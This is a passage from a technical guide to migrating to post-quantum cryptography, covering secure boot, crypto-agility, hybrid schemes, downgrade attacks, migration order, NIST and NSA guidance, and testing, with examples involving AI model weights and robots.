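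Several products can check post-quantum signatures at startup. Microchip's MEC175xB controllers, announced in 2025, support ML-DSA and LMS, and Lattice's MachXO5-NX TDQ chips from the same year also support XMSS. OpenTitan, an open design for security chips from Google and the nonprofit lowRISC, can check both an elliptic-curve signature and an SLH-DSA signature on the same boot program. For firmware in national security systems, the NSA's rules accept LMS, XMSS and the largest version of ML-DSA, but not SLH-DSA.

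These are mostly small control or security chips, which a designer can place next to a more powerful AI processor. The small chip checks the processor's boot program before letting the processor start. This helps when the AI processor's own ROM supports nothing newer than RSA, but someone who can open the machine and rewire the board may be able to bypass the check.

### Protecting machines already sold

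For a machine with an old algorithm in its ROM, the maker should first strengthen every signature check it can still change. An ordinary update, sent while the old signatures are still secure, can make the machine's update program require a post-quantum signature on everything it installs, including new boot programs. The ROM would still accept a forged boot program, but an attacker could no longer deliver one through the normal update channel and would need physical access or a flaw that lets them write to the memory directly.

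If the maker cannot or will not provide that update, the owner has fewer choices. The table uses invented prices to compare them for a factory with 50 robots that cost $100,000 each.

| Measure | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of the robots | $30,000 for ten gateways, and their upkeep | An attacker who connects behind a gateway or breaks into it |
| Restricted connections | 200 hours of technicians' time a year | An infected laptop or memory stick |
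| Replaced computing modules | $125,000, and new safety tests | Old chips elsewhere in the robot, such as motor controllers |
| Retirement six years early | $2 million in lost use | Attacks before the robots are gone |

A *gateway* is a small computer through which all of a machine's traffic passes. It can use a post-quantum connection to the outside and check a modern signature on each update before passing it on. The gateway will need security updates for as long as the robots run, and will probably have to be replaced at least once. Gateways suit machines that stay in one place. Many cars have an internal gateway between their internet connection and their brakes and steering, but only the carmaker can change it.

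Disconnecting a factory's robots from the internet costs almost nothing at first, but technicians must then spend an hour on each robot for each of four model updates a year. The factory may respond by updating less often, which would leave the robots with an outdated model and known software flaws. A hospital that disconnects a diagnostic device may lose the remote service that analyses its scans, so its doctors should be part of the decision.

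Replacing the computing module removes the old ROM and can provide a faster processor for newer models. This requires a module that fits, and the owner must request it before the supplier ends production. In a medical device, the new hardware may also need new regulatory approval, which can take longer than the engineering. The NSA had this kind of expense in mind when it warned about costly hardware replacement.

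None of the physical measures works for a satellite. Satellite operators often have a better option, because they load secret symmetric keys before launch and use them instead of public-key signatures to authenticate commands. Makers of other machines can do the same if each unit left the factory with its own secret key and they kept a copy. The maker then has to guard its copies of the keys, because anyone who stole them could send false updates to every machine.

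Early retirement is usually the most expensive choice. The figure in the table assumes that each robot loses value evenly over 15 years, so six lost years cost $40,000 a robot. Early retirement makes sense when a forged update could injure people and the cheaper measures leave too much risk, or when the machine is close to replacement. Selling the robots second-hand would recover some of the money but pass the security risk to a buyer who may connect them to the internet again. Before the robots leave the factory, the owner should erase the model and any keys that give access to other systems.

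## Designing systems whose cryptography can be replaced

The factory with 50 old robots had only unattractive choices because the robots' maker had assumed that one signature algorithm would last as long as the machines. Designers can instead prepare for a change of algorithm. *Crypto-agility* is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without losing security or interrupting operation. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applies the term to everything from protocols and applications to chips. The update of 29 June 2026 keeps the same definition.

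Agility includes taking algorithms out of use as well as adding new ones. A server that supports 30 combinations of algorithms but cannot switch off the weakest without losing customers is not agile. A company that migrated by changing every mention of RSA in its code to ML-KEM is not agile either, because if somebody breaks ML-KEM, its programmers will have to find and edit all the same places again. In Mosca's inequality, agility shortens the migration time y for every later change.

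Replacing cryptography can take decades if systems aren't designed for it. NIST standardised AES in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. After the first serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. It now wants the last uses of SHA-1 gone by the end of 2030, 25 years after the attack.

### Finding and labelling the cryptography

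An organisation can replace only the cryptography it knows about, so it needs an inventory of the algorithms and key lengths in its programs, devices, certificates and stored files, and of what each of them protects. Barker and colleagues suggest starting with the most valuable data and extending the tools that already track equipment and software flaws. They also want suppliers to list the cryptographic components in their products. An organisation without an inventory responds to news of a weakness by emailing every department to ask who still uses the algorithm. When the US government issued its warning on 2 December 2026 without naming an algorithm, an operator with a good inventory could at least count its RSA and P-256 keys the same day.

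Files and messages also need an *algorithm identifier*, a short code for the algorithm the sender used. If every encrypted weight file has one in its header, a program that opens the file in 2034 can select the right method, and a search of the headers finds every file that still depends on RSA. In *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), Housley (2015) calls identifiers "a minimal step" towards agility, because people still have to install the new algorithm and switch off the old one.

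A protocol tied to one algorithm is hard to fix when that algorithm proves weak, as happened with early Wi-Fi. The first standard offered only one encryption method, WEP, and its designers built many other details of the protocol around it. When researchers found that WEP was weak, the industry needed a very large effort to specify and deploy a replacement, and the need to keep old equipment working made this harder.

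A protocol can label each algorithm separately or give one label to a complete set, called a *cipher suite*. Five key exchanges, four signature algorithms and three ciphers need 12 labels if labelled separately, but 60 if every possible suite has its own. With separate labels, each program has to work out which combinations are acceptable, whereas defining suites settles that in advance. Either approach can work, but if a label leaves out something important, such as the key length, two products may claim to support the same algorithm and still fail to connect.

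### Keeping algorithm choices out of the application

A program that uses cryptography should not have to specify the algorithm. It can call a shared library with a request such as "encrypt this file" or "check this signature", and the library selects the algorithm. In cloud systems, a small helper program beside each service can handle all its encrypted connections. Updating the helpers changes the cryptography for hundreds of services without modifying the services.

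When this layer is missing, algorithm names and key lengths turn up throughout the code, as P-256 did in Sigstore.

A shared library does not help if its commands fit only one kind of algorithm. With elliptic curves, two computers that already know each other's public keys can compute the same secret without exchanging anything more. With ML-KEM, one computer has to generate the secret using the other's public key and then send a message that only the other can decrypt. A program written for the elliptic-curve pattern therefore needs an extra message to use ML-KEM, which can mean redesigning the protocol. A designer can test for this problem early by trying two algorithms that work differently, even if the product will ship with only one.

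Administrators also need a policy, kept outside the code, that can forbid an algorithm. It should have separate rules for creating and for reading protected data. Under the kind of policy Barker and colleagues describe, encrypting with Triple DES fails, but decrypting an old file with it may still succeed. A weight store could likewise forbid using RSA to wrap new keys in 2028 but allow using it to unwrap old ones for another six months, while a program re-encrypts the files. As with signatures, the policy must override any identifier in the file.

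If each program has its own settings, a retired algorithm stays in use wherever somebody forgot to change the default. Web browsers kept supporting the weak cipher RC4 until an engineer, Andrei Popov, campaigned for internet standards to prohibit it, which they did in 2015.

### Leaving room for the replacement and a safe way to install it

New algorithms often need more space than old ones. A database with a 72-byte field for a P-256 signature can't hold even the smallest ML-DSA signature, which is 2,420 bytes. A four-byte length field in front of the signature would have allowed any size up to four gigabytes. Other limits are harder to remove. WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections between computers, requires its opening message to fit in one packet of roughly 1,200 bytes, as Hashimoto, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting PQ WireGuard*. The public key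 for the middle version of ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes, which leaves almost no room for the rest of the message.

Hardware designers have to pay for spare capacity years before anyone uses it. A circuit made for one algorithm can't run another, although chips called field-programmable gate arrays let their owner rearrange the circuits after purchase. Where no change will be possible, Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative version of each algorithm. A lack of spare capacity often goes unnoticed until the first trial of a new algorithm, when a device runs out of memory or rejects a message for being too long.

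The replacement then has to reach the system through an update path that only the maker can use. In a vehicle or robot, that path includes the secure-boot checks. If the path relies on the algorithm that needs replacing, the system can't distinguish the maker's update from a forged one once that algorithm is broken.

Even an intact update path can be slow. According to Housley, specifying SHA-256 as the replacement for SHA-1 was fairly quick, but it took more than five more years for SHA-256 to be widely used. Many software makers included the new algorithm only in their next major release. Updated firmware for consumer devices was hard to find or did not exist, and infrastructure operators waited until all their customers could use the new algorithm. Medical and safety equipment often also needs certification before an update. A maker can prepare by getting a second algorithm certified and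 installed while the first is still secure, so that switching later requires only a change of settings.

A named person has to be responsible for each of these tasks and have the authority to carry it out. Otherwise the security team may forbid an algorithm while the team running the servers leaves it on for fear of losing a customer. Barker and colleagues recommend that one official lead the whole effort. They describe four levels of maturity, from organisations where each team chooses its own cryptography to those where executives receive regular measurements and consider agility in business decisions. A successful practice replacement is stronger evidence that an organisation can replace its cryptography than a high maturity rating is.

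### How a hybrid combines two algorithms

A hybrid can keep a system secure while its owner replaces a broken algorithm, provided the two results are combined correctly. In a hybrid key exchange, the computers obtain one secret, K₁, from elliptic curves and another, K₂, from ML-KEM. They feed both into a hash function, H, together with a record of the messages they exchanged, T:

K = H(K₁, K₂, T)

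An eavesdropper who learns only one of K₁ and K₂ still can't compute K. A poorly chosen rule for combining the two secrets would lose this benefit. If the computers built a 256-bit key by taking 128 bits from each secret, an eavesdropper who broke one exchange would have only 128 bits left to guess.

When a system signs with two algorithms, whether the pair is stronger or weaker than one signature depends on whether the verifier requires both signatures or accepts either. Suppose each algorithm has a 10% chance of being broken by 2040, and the breaks are independent. The chance that an attacker could forge a signed message by then is 1% if the verifier requires both signatures and 19% if it accepts either.

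| Pair of signatures | Verifier's rule | Chance that forgery becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated algorithms | Accept either signature | 19% |
| Unrelated algorithms | Require both signatures | 1% |
| Two structured-lattice algorithms | Require both signatures | About 8% |

During a migration, a signer may attach both an old and a new signature so that every customer can check at least one. Verifiers may then accept either, so an attacker who breaks the old algorithm can forge the old signature and omit the new one. Customers gain the added protection of two signatures only once their software requires both.

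The last row assumes that eight of the ten percentage points come from a single advance in lattice mathematics that would break both algorithms. The figure is invented, but it shows why two lattice schemes are a poor pair. A shared failure is easier to imagine after the lattice results of late 2026.

TLS 1.0, the 1999 version of the protocol that protects web connections, was an early hybrid with a similar weakness. It derived its keys by combining MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions descended from an older design called MD4. Wang's team published attacks on both within about a year of each other. TLS 1.0's key derivation survived because it didn't depend on the property those attacks broke, so the pairing was never really tested.

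In its advice on the lattice results, CIRG also recommends designing systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly. It urges NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key systems of diverse design, even if they are less efficient. These alternatives need to be standardised before a break, because a standard that takes five years to write would not help if a scheme were broken next month. In March 2025, NIST selected HQC, a key exchange based on error-correcting codes, as an alternative to ML-KEM.

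Following CIRG's advice to use the highest security level an application supports usually adds little overhead. For example, moving from the smallest version of ML-KEM to the largest adds 768 bytes to the public key. The larger version would not help if somebody found a fast attack on the whole family, but a second algorithm based on different mathematics covers that risk.

A hybrid that adds an elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM sends only 32 more bytes in each direction. Hybrid certificates add more overhead, because somebody has to certify two public keys. Barker and colleagues compare two arrangements. A single certificate can contain both keys, but its root of trust will need replacing again when the older algorithm is no longer allowed. With two separate certificates, verifiers have to check two chains, but the organisation can later retire the old chain by no longer issuing certificates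 under it. The second arrangement is better for an organisation that expects to drop the older algorithm within a few years.

### The case against offering a choice

Agile protocols usually let the two ends *negotiate*. A browser lists the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. In a *downgrade attack*, someone who controls the network between them makes them settle on a weaker algorithm than either would have chosen.

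Bhargavan's *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* lists three attacks on TLS that exploited obsolete options. In the 1990s, US export rules led software makers to include deliberately weak 512-bit keys, and many servers still accepted these long after the rules changed.

| Attack | Published | Obsolete option |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 512-bit RSA |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, an older form of public-key exchange |
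| SLOTH | January 2016 | Signatures using MD5 |

In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues measured how serious the Logjam attack was. After a week of preparatory computation, they could break an individual weak key exchange in about a minute. They found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit parameters, so the week's computation exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular secure websites. Most of those connections would normally have used a stronger key exchange. Browser makers responded by removing the option to use short keys.

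Protocols can defend against downgrades by having both ends check, before sending data, that they saw the same negotiation. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the server signs a record of the negotiation. This works only while the signature algorithm is secure, and Housley warns that any single algorithm chosen to protect negotiation will eventually weaken. Most web servers still sign with RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker who could forge those signatures during a connection could rewrite the negotiation or impersonate the server, even if both ends supported ML-KEM.

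Negotiation also makes a protocol harder to analyse. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* points out that most studies examine one combination of algorithms at a time. Such a study can show that a strong combination is secure but miss an attack that works because the protocol also supports a weak one.

Each option also adds code, and programmers are less likely to notice errors in code that hardly anyone runs. When switching is easy, administrators under pressure can also switch to a weaker algorithm. After researchers announced an attack called BEAST on some uses of TLS, many sites turned off modern algorithms and went back to older ones that were clearly weaker.

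Old options are also hard to remove, since some customer nearly always still needs them. Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Against Cipher Agility in Cryptography Protocols* compares an agile protocol to a wall built in a strange way, with a lattice of mortar put up first so that the residents can swap the bricks whenever they like.

### One fixed suite for each version

*WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) instead gives every connection the same key exchange, cipher and hash function. If any of these is broken, everyone has to update. In return, attackers have no weaker suite to select, administrators have no algorithm settings to get wrong, and the Linux version needed fewer than 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review.

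In August 2018, James Bottomley, a Linux developer, objected that a popular program would one day face a "crypto failure day". Its users would then have to choose between cutting off everyone who had not updated and hurriedly adding support for a second version. Donenfeld (2018) replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that WireGuard already had room for new versions. Every message begins with a type number, and a new version can use new numbers while the old one continues to work. WireGuard therefore has a form of agility, but for the entire suite rather than for individual algorithms.

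The move to post-quantum cryptography shows how well this works in practice. WireGuard has always let two computers mix in a symmetric key that their owners exchanged beforehand, which protects recorded traffic from a quantum computer if the key stays secret. This is more practical for a few fixed sites than for thousands of laptops. In April 2026, nine years after Donenfeld's paper, *Adding message type 5/6 for PQC* (Spooren, 2026) proposed a new version for everyone else. It would combine the existing elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM and Classic McEliece, a much older system based on error-correcting codes.

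Spooren's new messages would be 1,104 and 1,032 bytes long, just small enough for one packet each. The McEliece public key would be about 524 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for WireGuard's current keys, but the two ends would exchange it in advance. Existing installations would ignore the new message types, as Donenfeld had intended. This was one developer's proposal, and WireGuard had not adopted it. The version numbers had made a replacement possible, but somebody still had to design one that fit, get it into the Linux kernel and persuade users to install it.

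Running two versions side by side also brings back the risk of a downgrade attack, in which an attacker blocks the new messages and waits for the computers to try the old ones. Spooren's design prevents this by refusing old-style connections from any computer that has a post-quantum key on file, so once a pair of computers has switched, an attacker can't force it back.

The two camps' slogans exaggerate their disagreement. Barker and colleagues also want protocols with few options and would delete an algorithm once it is disallowed, while Donenfeld accepts that WireGuard will need new versions. They disagree about whether the two ends should be able to choose an algorithm when they connect, and the answer depends mainly on who controls those ends.

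A developer that owns both data centres should use one fixed suite. It can update every machine within days and then turn off the old version, so negotiation would add risk for little benefit. It should have a tested next version ready, based on different mathematics, because a break in a single suite affects every connection at once. Adrian and colleagues estimated that breaking one widely shared set of 1024-bit parameters would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites.

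The public web needs negotiation because nobody can make billions of browsers and servers switch on the same day. The list of suites they can choose from should be short. Housley's ideal is two independent suites that every product must support, so that the second is already in place if the first fails. Both need regular use, or the fallback may not work when people need it.

Software for stored files can usually write with a single fixed cryptographic suite, identified by a version number. It must also read several older versions, because a model archive can't negotiate the suite of a file written in 2026.

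### Three systems compared

The table applies the requirements to a developer's encrypted weight store, a registry where other people download signed models, and a vehicle's computer.

| Requirement | Weight store | Model registry | Vehicle computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every key on the path to each file | Algorithms in signatures, certificates, timestamps and logs | Every signature check, for each hardware version |
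| Identifiers | Suite number in the file header | Algorithm named in each signature file | Signature type in each update |
| Software layer | Programs ask the key service to unwrap keys | One library for all checks | One update program for all components |
| Policy | No new RSA wrapping, and a last date for unwrapping | Old signatures only with proof of an early date | No old signatures after the switch |
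| Spare capacity | Disk space and time to rewrite the files | Room for 50-kilobyte signatures | Memory, and a second algorithm in the ROM |
| Update path | The company's own software releases | New versions of the checking tool | Signed updates, online or in a workshop |
| Owner | Head of weight security | Registry's security lead | Maker's update team until the last vehicle is scrapped |

The weight store is the easiest of the three to change, because one company controls the files, the keys and the programs that read them. Suppose the store holds 500 files of one terabyte each and the company can rewrite one gigabyte per second. Re-encrypting everything would take just under six days. The company would need spare disk space for only one file, because it could re-encrypt the files one at a time and delete each old copy after checking the new one.

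The registry can add a new signature to every model in an afternoon, but its users may take years to install software that checks it. The registry should therefore release that software well before it stops issuing old signatures. It can also count how many downloads come from old versions of the software and warn those users directly.

For the vehicle, most of the work has to happen before production. Extra memory might add a dollar to each of 100,000 vehicles, and a manager trying to cut costs could easily remove it as unused. The person responsible for updates should have to approve the removal, because saving $100,000 could lead to replacing computers at several hundred dollars each.

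### What agility cannot reach

Replacing an algorithm does not protect encrypted data that an attacker has already copied. Even a company that switches its key exchange within a day of hearing about a break only limits how much more vulnerable data an attacker can collect.

A better software design also cannot change a key or a signature check that the factory fixed in silicon. Such a device can switch only to the second algorithm and spare keys already in its chip, and it can exhaust those too. If the ROM supports two algorithms and researchers break both, the owner has no replacement, just like the owner of an older machine whose only algorithm is broken.

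Developers also can't replace the cryptography on copies they don't control. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can publish a new signature but can't attach it to the copies on their disks, or to the many altered versions that others have made. A user who relies on an old copy with only a P-256 signature may never learn that the signature can no longer be trusted. Developers sometimes also supply encrypted weights to customers who run the model on their own premises. A contract can require these customers to re-encrypt the files and delete the old versions, and the developer can withhold new releases from any who refuse, but it can't re-encrypt backups that customers have forgotten about.

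## Ordering the migration and checking that it is complete

An organisation may be able to replace any of its cryptography, but it cannot replace all of it at once, because the same few engineers usually have to do the work. Suppose a company trains large models, publishes some of them and builds the factory robot with a vision model inside. At the start of 2027 it still uses RSA or elliptic curves almost everywhere, and it has to decide which jobs those engineers should do first.

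### An order of work

The company can rank the jobs by what it permanently loses through delay.

| Place | Job | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key exchange that carries weights and other long-lived secrets | Attackers can record every transfer in the meantime |
| 2 | Roots of trust in hardware about to go into production | Nothing until the design is final, then a weakness in every unit for life |
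| 3 | Signatures on models and updates | More old evidence to renew, and more verifiers that know only the old algorithm |
| 4 | Everything else, such as website certificates and short-lived internal traffic | Little, if the company finishes before a break |

Key exchange comes first because eavesdroppers can already record transfers to decrypt later. If the company sends a new version of its weights to 20 sites every month, a six-month delay lets an eavesdropper record 120 more transfers. Changing the key exchange is also usually the quickest of the four jobs, since it mostly means updating software at both ends.

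The chip factory sets the deadline for the second job, the robot's boot ROM. If the ROM has to be final in six weeks, it should temporarily come before the key exchange. Delaying the key exchange by six weeks would expose about 30 more transfers, but missing the factory's deadline would leave every robot with the old algorithm until 2042.

Signatures can wait a little longer because the company can still withdraw an old algorithm shortly before it breaks. But the company should start right away on releasing the new checking software, which users can be slow to install, and on getting post-quantum timestamps for existing P-256 signatures.

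All of this depends on an inventory, but the company can start with a small one. Tracing the path of the weights might take two weeks, and the engineers can then begin on the key exchange while colleagues catalogue the rest. AI can speed up the search. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal tool that finds cryptography in Cloudflare's code and shows what depends on it. A search of the company's own code will still miss an algorithm inside a supplier's appliance, and The Rundown AI's *Big Tech urges faster encryption upgrades after AI discoveries* (2026) notes that a business may be unable to finish until several suppliers have upgraded. The company should therefore ask suppliers for upgrade dates at the start, even for jobs ranked fourth.

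### When signatures should come first

Some specialists would migrate signatures first. Cloudflare argued in April 2026 that leaks of recorded data are severe but broken authentication is catastrophic, according to Quantum Computing Report. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge credentials and use them to get in through any remote login that still relied on the old algorithms. At an AI company, the intruder could steal the current weights instead of decrypting old ones, or alter a model before release.

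A second argument for this order is that the first large quantum computers will be scarce. If one takes three days to break an elliptic-curve key, its owner can break about 120 keys a year. Most web connections use a fresh key, so a year of work would expose only about 120 recorded connections. Breaking a single software-signing key would let the owner sign software for every device that trusts it. This argument is weaker for model weights, because one recorded transfer contains the whole model and an intelligence service might be willing to spend three days on it.

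Putting signatures first is right for an organisation that has already moved its key exchange or has few lasting secrets. A laboratory that publishes all its weights gains little from hiding the downloads, but its users could be harmed if someone released an altered model in its name. Signatures should also come first if anyone announces a practical attack on an algorithm that the organisation's devices still accept. Forgeries could then begin at once, and moving the key exchange would not protect traffic that attackers had already recorded.

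The two jobs also take different amounts of time. Say the company starts in January 2027 and needs one year for key exchange and five for signatures, and a break comes at the start of 2032. If it waits to start on signatures until key exchange is finished, it will be done at the start of 2033, a year too late. If it starts both at once, it will finish just in time. Key exchange should therefore have priority for people and money, but work on signatures should begin at the same time.

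### What NIST and the NSA advise

NIST's October 2026 transition report supports starting with key exchange. According to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, agencies and their suppliers should move to ML-KEM first for data that is particularly sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. In the report, NIST allows hybrids for particularly sensitive systems, although these require more computation, and urges agencies to examine their suppliers' cryptography as well as their own. NIST wrote the report mainly for federal agencies but also recommends it to technology providers and other organisations planning a migration (NIST, 2026).

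Buyers will soon have better ways to examine suppliers. EconoTimes reports that the White House's June order calls for public guidance within 270 days on the minimum contents of a *cryptographic bill of materials*, a list of the cryptography inside a product. The guidance is therefore due by 19 March 2027.

The NSA's guidance of 2 December has a narrower audience. NSA (2026) addressed its announcement to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) goes through the six steps in the guidance:

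1. Make an inventory of the cryptography in use.
2. Configure TLS to drop its weaker options.
3. Set up new certification authorities.
4. Reissue certificates and sign software again.
5. Update firmware.
6. Sort out what nobody can fix, and watch it closely.

An operator can take some of these steps within days, but others depend on earlier steps. For example, nobody can issue the certificates in step 4 until the authorities in step 3 exist. For equipment that ends up in step 6, Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* quotes Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare, who suggests sending the equipment's traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel. This protects the traffic but doesn't change how the equipment itself checks signatures.

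Matishak and Martin report that the NSA also told operators to find and remove several algorithms not approved for national security systems, including some that widely protect websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. These include most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them, but an operator who finds P-256 on a classified network has found a breach of existing rules. NIST still accepts P-256 until the end of 2030, however, and a private AI company can replace it in an order based on its own risks.

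For systems that cannot yet migrate, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A 3,072-bit key is far harder to factor than a 2,048-bit one on ordinary computers, but only a few times harder on a quantum computer. The larger key may suit an old controller that can check only RSA signatures and will leave service in 2029, but it is a poor choice for transferring weights that must stay secret for ten years.

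The NSA warned that leaving post-quantum protection out of a purchase "could create persistent vulnerabilities", and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. The warning also applies to buyers outside national security. A buyer of AI servers should name each function that needs post-quantum support: startup checks, firmware updates, attestation and network connections. Otherwise a seller can truthfully describe a server as supporting ML-KEM even if its boot ROM supports only RSA.

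### How far migration has got

In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that over 65% of human traffic to its network used post-quantum encryption. By December the figure was 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share grew by about one percentage point a month. At that pace, the remaining 27% would take more than two years to migrate, and the last part of a migration is usually the slowest.

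The figure is high partly because browsers update themselves. It covers connections that people make to Cloudflare, not a Python program's downloads of weights or the links between an AI company's own data centres. All the connections it covers still use older certificates to prove the website's identity.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, found a similar imbalance in products. Suppliers are shipping post-quantum key exchange, but signatures lag behind (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). This lag makes the 2031 federal deadline for signatures harder to meet than its extra year suggests.

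Government agencies may also find that very little of the working post-quantum software is certified for them to buy. R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic products, by September 2026. Regenscheid's much larger numbers for March counted tests of individual algorithms, whereas this certificate covers the product that contains them. According to EconoTimes, NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all the technology now in use could take 10 to 20 years.

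Several large companies aim to finish much sooner. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought its target for full migration forward from 2029 to 2027. Coker gives 2029 as the target for both Google and Microsoft. On 2 December, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in a statement supporting migration "as soon as possible". However, Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports no target date in the statement.

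| Company | Target for full migration |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | End of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Microsoft | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No date in the joint statement |

Cloudflare's plan has an earlier milestone that outsiders can check. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare wants to be able to issue a new type of website certificate by the end of March 2027. Its April 2026 plan had scheduled Merkle Tree Certificates, which let one signature cover a large batch of websites, for mid-2027.

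Cloudflare's target covers its products and internal systems, but not a customer's own servers. The company also wants its critical suppliers to protect its data with the new algorithms. A company that keeps weights with a cloud provider should ask for separate dates for storage, the key management service and attestation, because one late component can undo the benefit of the others.

### Testing that the work is complete

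A migration is complete when systems use the new protection and refuse the old one. Few organisations seem ready to check this. EconoTimes reports that in October government auditors found gaps at large US agencies, including missing plans for post-quantum testing.

The company should begin by recording which algorithm each connection uses. In TLS 1.3, the most common hybrid appears in logs as X25519MLKEM768. Cloudflare's product support page lists key agreement and signatures separately, and warns that support at Cloudflare's end gives full protection only if the other party supports the new algorithms too. The company therefore needs evidence from real connections, and it should count them separately for each kind of data they carry. If a million chatbot connections use the hybrid and all 240 weight transfers use only elliptic curves, a report on total traffic will show 99.98% success.

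Sampling can also mislead by missing rare jobs. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen connections use the old exchange, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 still do. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but a week of logs can miss a backup that runs every January. Engineers should run such jobs deliberately during the test.

Next, the company has to confirm that its systems refuse the old algorithms. A test program can offer each server only an elliptic-curve exchange, and the connection should fail. The engineers also need to try the program on a machine known to accept that exchange, because a firewall blocking the program could otherwise look like a server refusing the connection. They should then point the company's own software at a test server that supports nothing newer and check that the software refuses to send anything. Software updates can restore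 old settings, so the engineers need to repeat these tests after each update.

A public chatbot can't pass this test yet. If its visitors resemble Cloudflare's, refusing the old exchange would block more than a quarter of their connections. The company can record this as an exception with a review date and keep long-lived secrets off that service.

To test its signatures, the company should take its oldest signed model from the archive and check it on a new computer with current tools. The computer should have no access to the company's internal systems, because an auditor in 2036 may not have any either. The tools should accept the genuine model and reject both a copy with one changed byte and a copy whose old signature is missing its proof of date. If the test succeeds only after someone supplies a file from outside the archive, the archive is incomplete.

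For devices, the hardest case is a robot that has been in storage since it left the factory. The tester should start from the oldest software the maker still supports and update the robot to the current release through the normal channel. The oldest software may not recognise ML-DSA, in which case the robot will first need an intermediate release that the old software can verify with the old algorithm. The maker has to keep that release available and must get it onto stored robots before the old algorithm breaks. The tester should then check that the updated robot rejects a harmless file signed only with the old algorithm. A robot that has just been factory reset needs the same test, since the Chromecast repair was hardest for owners who had reset their devices.

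The last test is a timed replacement. The company picks one service, such as transfers between two data centres, and replaces its key exchange as if somebody had just broken it. It measures the time from management's decision until the last machine refuses the old exchange. If nine-tenths of the machines switch within three weeks but a forgotten backup server takes 14 weeks, the migration time to use in Mosca's inequality is 14 weeks. The staff who would be on duty in a real emergency should do the work, because a trial run by the system's designer will probably be quicker than a real replacement.

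### False signs of success

Some announcements of progress are more publicity than engineering. In *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* (Poireault, 2026), security consultant Gregory Carpenter said that several large organisations were doing more "quantum signalling" than real deployment. A company can also unintentionally mislead itself about its progress.

| Sign of success | What may still be wrong | Better evidence |
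|---|---|---|
| The server offers ML-KEM | The programs that connect to it never choose it | Logs of the algorithm in use |
| The public website uses a hybrid | The link behind it, to the company's own server, uses elliptic curves | A test of every link |
| Every new model has an ML-DSA signature | Users' tools still accept an old signature alone | A test file with only the old signature |
| The supplier's bill of materials lists ML-DSA | The product contains the code but has it switched off | A test of the installed product |
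| The inventory lists no more RSA | The search missed backups, devices or suppliers | A comparison with network logs |

Poireault notes that official guidelines explain how to use bills of materials to prove a migration. These are good evidence of what a product contains, but weaker evidence of how its owner has configured it.

### What migration costs and how haste can harm

In the best-known public estimate, the White House said in July 2024 that migrating the US government's priority systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. It called the figure highly uncertain, and the estimate predates the 2026 order that set earlier deadlines. Much of the money would go toward replacing systems that cannot support the new algorithms.

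A few systems can account for most of the cost of a migration. In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 systems to migrate, and a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000.

| Systems | Work needed on each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Two days to change settings and test | $360,000 |
| 15 | 60 days to rewrite software | $900,000 |
| 5 | Replacement at $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last 20 of the 200 systems account for 84% of the $2.26 million cost. A manager who extrapolated from the first 100 would expect to pay about $400,000 for all 200. The company should identify the difficult systems during the inventory, while it can still combine their replacement with purchases it has already planned.

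Urgent official warnings can lead managers to skip such planning. R Street Institute argues that the NSA's word "immediate" should mean starting work now on budgets, supplier talks and the inventory. Forcing new algorithms onto equipment that cannot yet handle them would cause outages. NIST likewise asked for "both urgency and care" the day after the NSA's warning.

Rushing is most dangerous when a mistake can't be undone. An engineer who re-encrypts the weight archive and deletes the old files before testing the new key could destroy the company's only copy. Burning the wrong fuse in a robot could stop it from ever starting again. The company should test each of these changes on spare equipment, then on perhaps 1% of its systems for a week, before going further. In an emergency it may have to accept more disruption, but it can often gain time by suspending the risky activity. Switching off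 remote updates to the robots for a week would probably do less harm than sending out an untested boot program.

During the rollout, engineers will want to be able to return to the old algorithm if something fails. This is sensible for a few weeks, provided the fallback switches off automatically on a fixed date. Only the person responsible for the migration should be able to extend the fallback.
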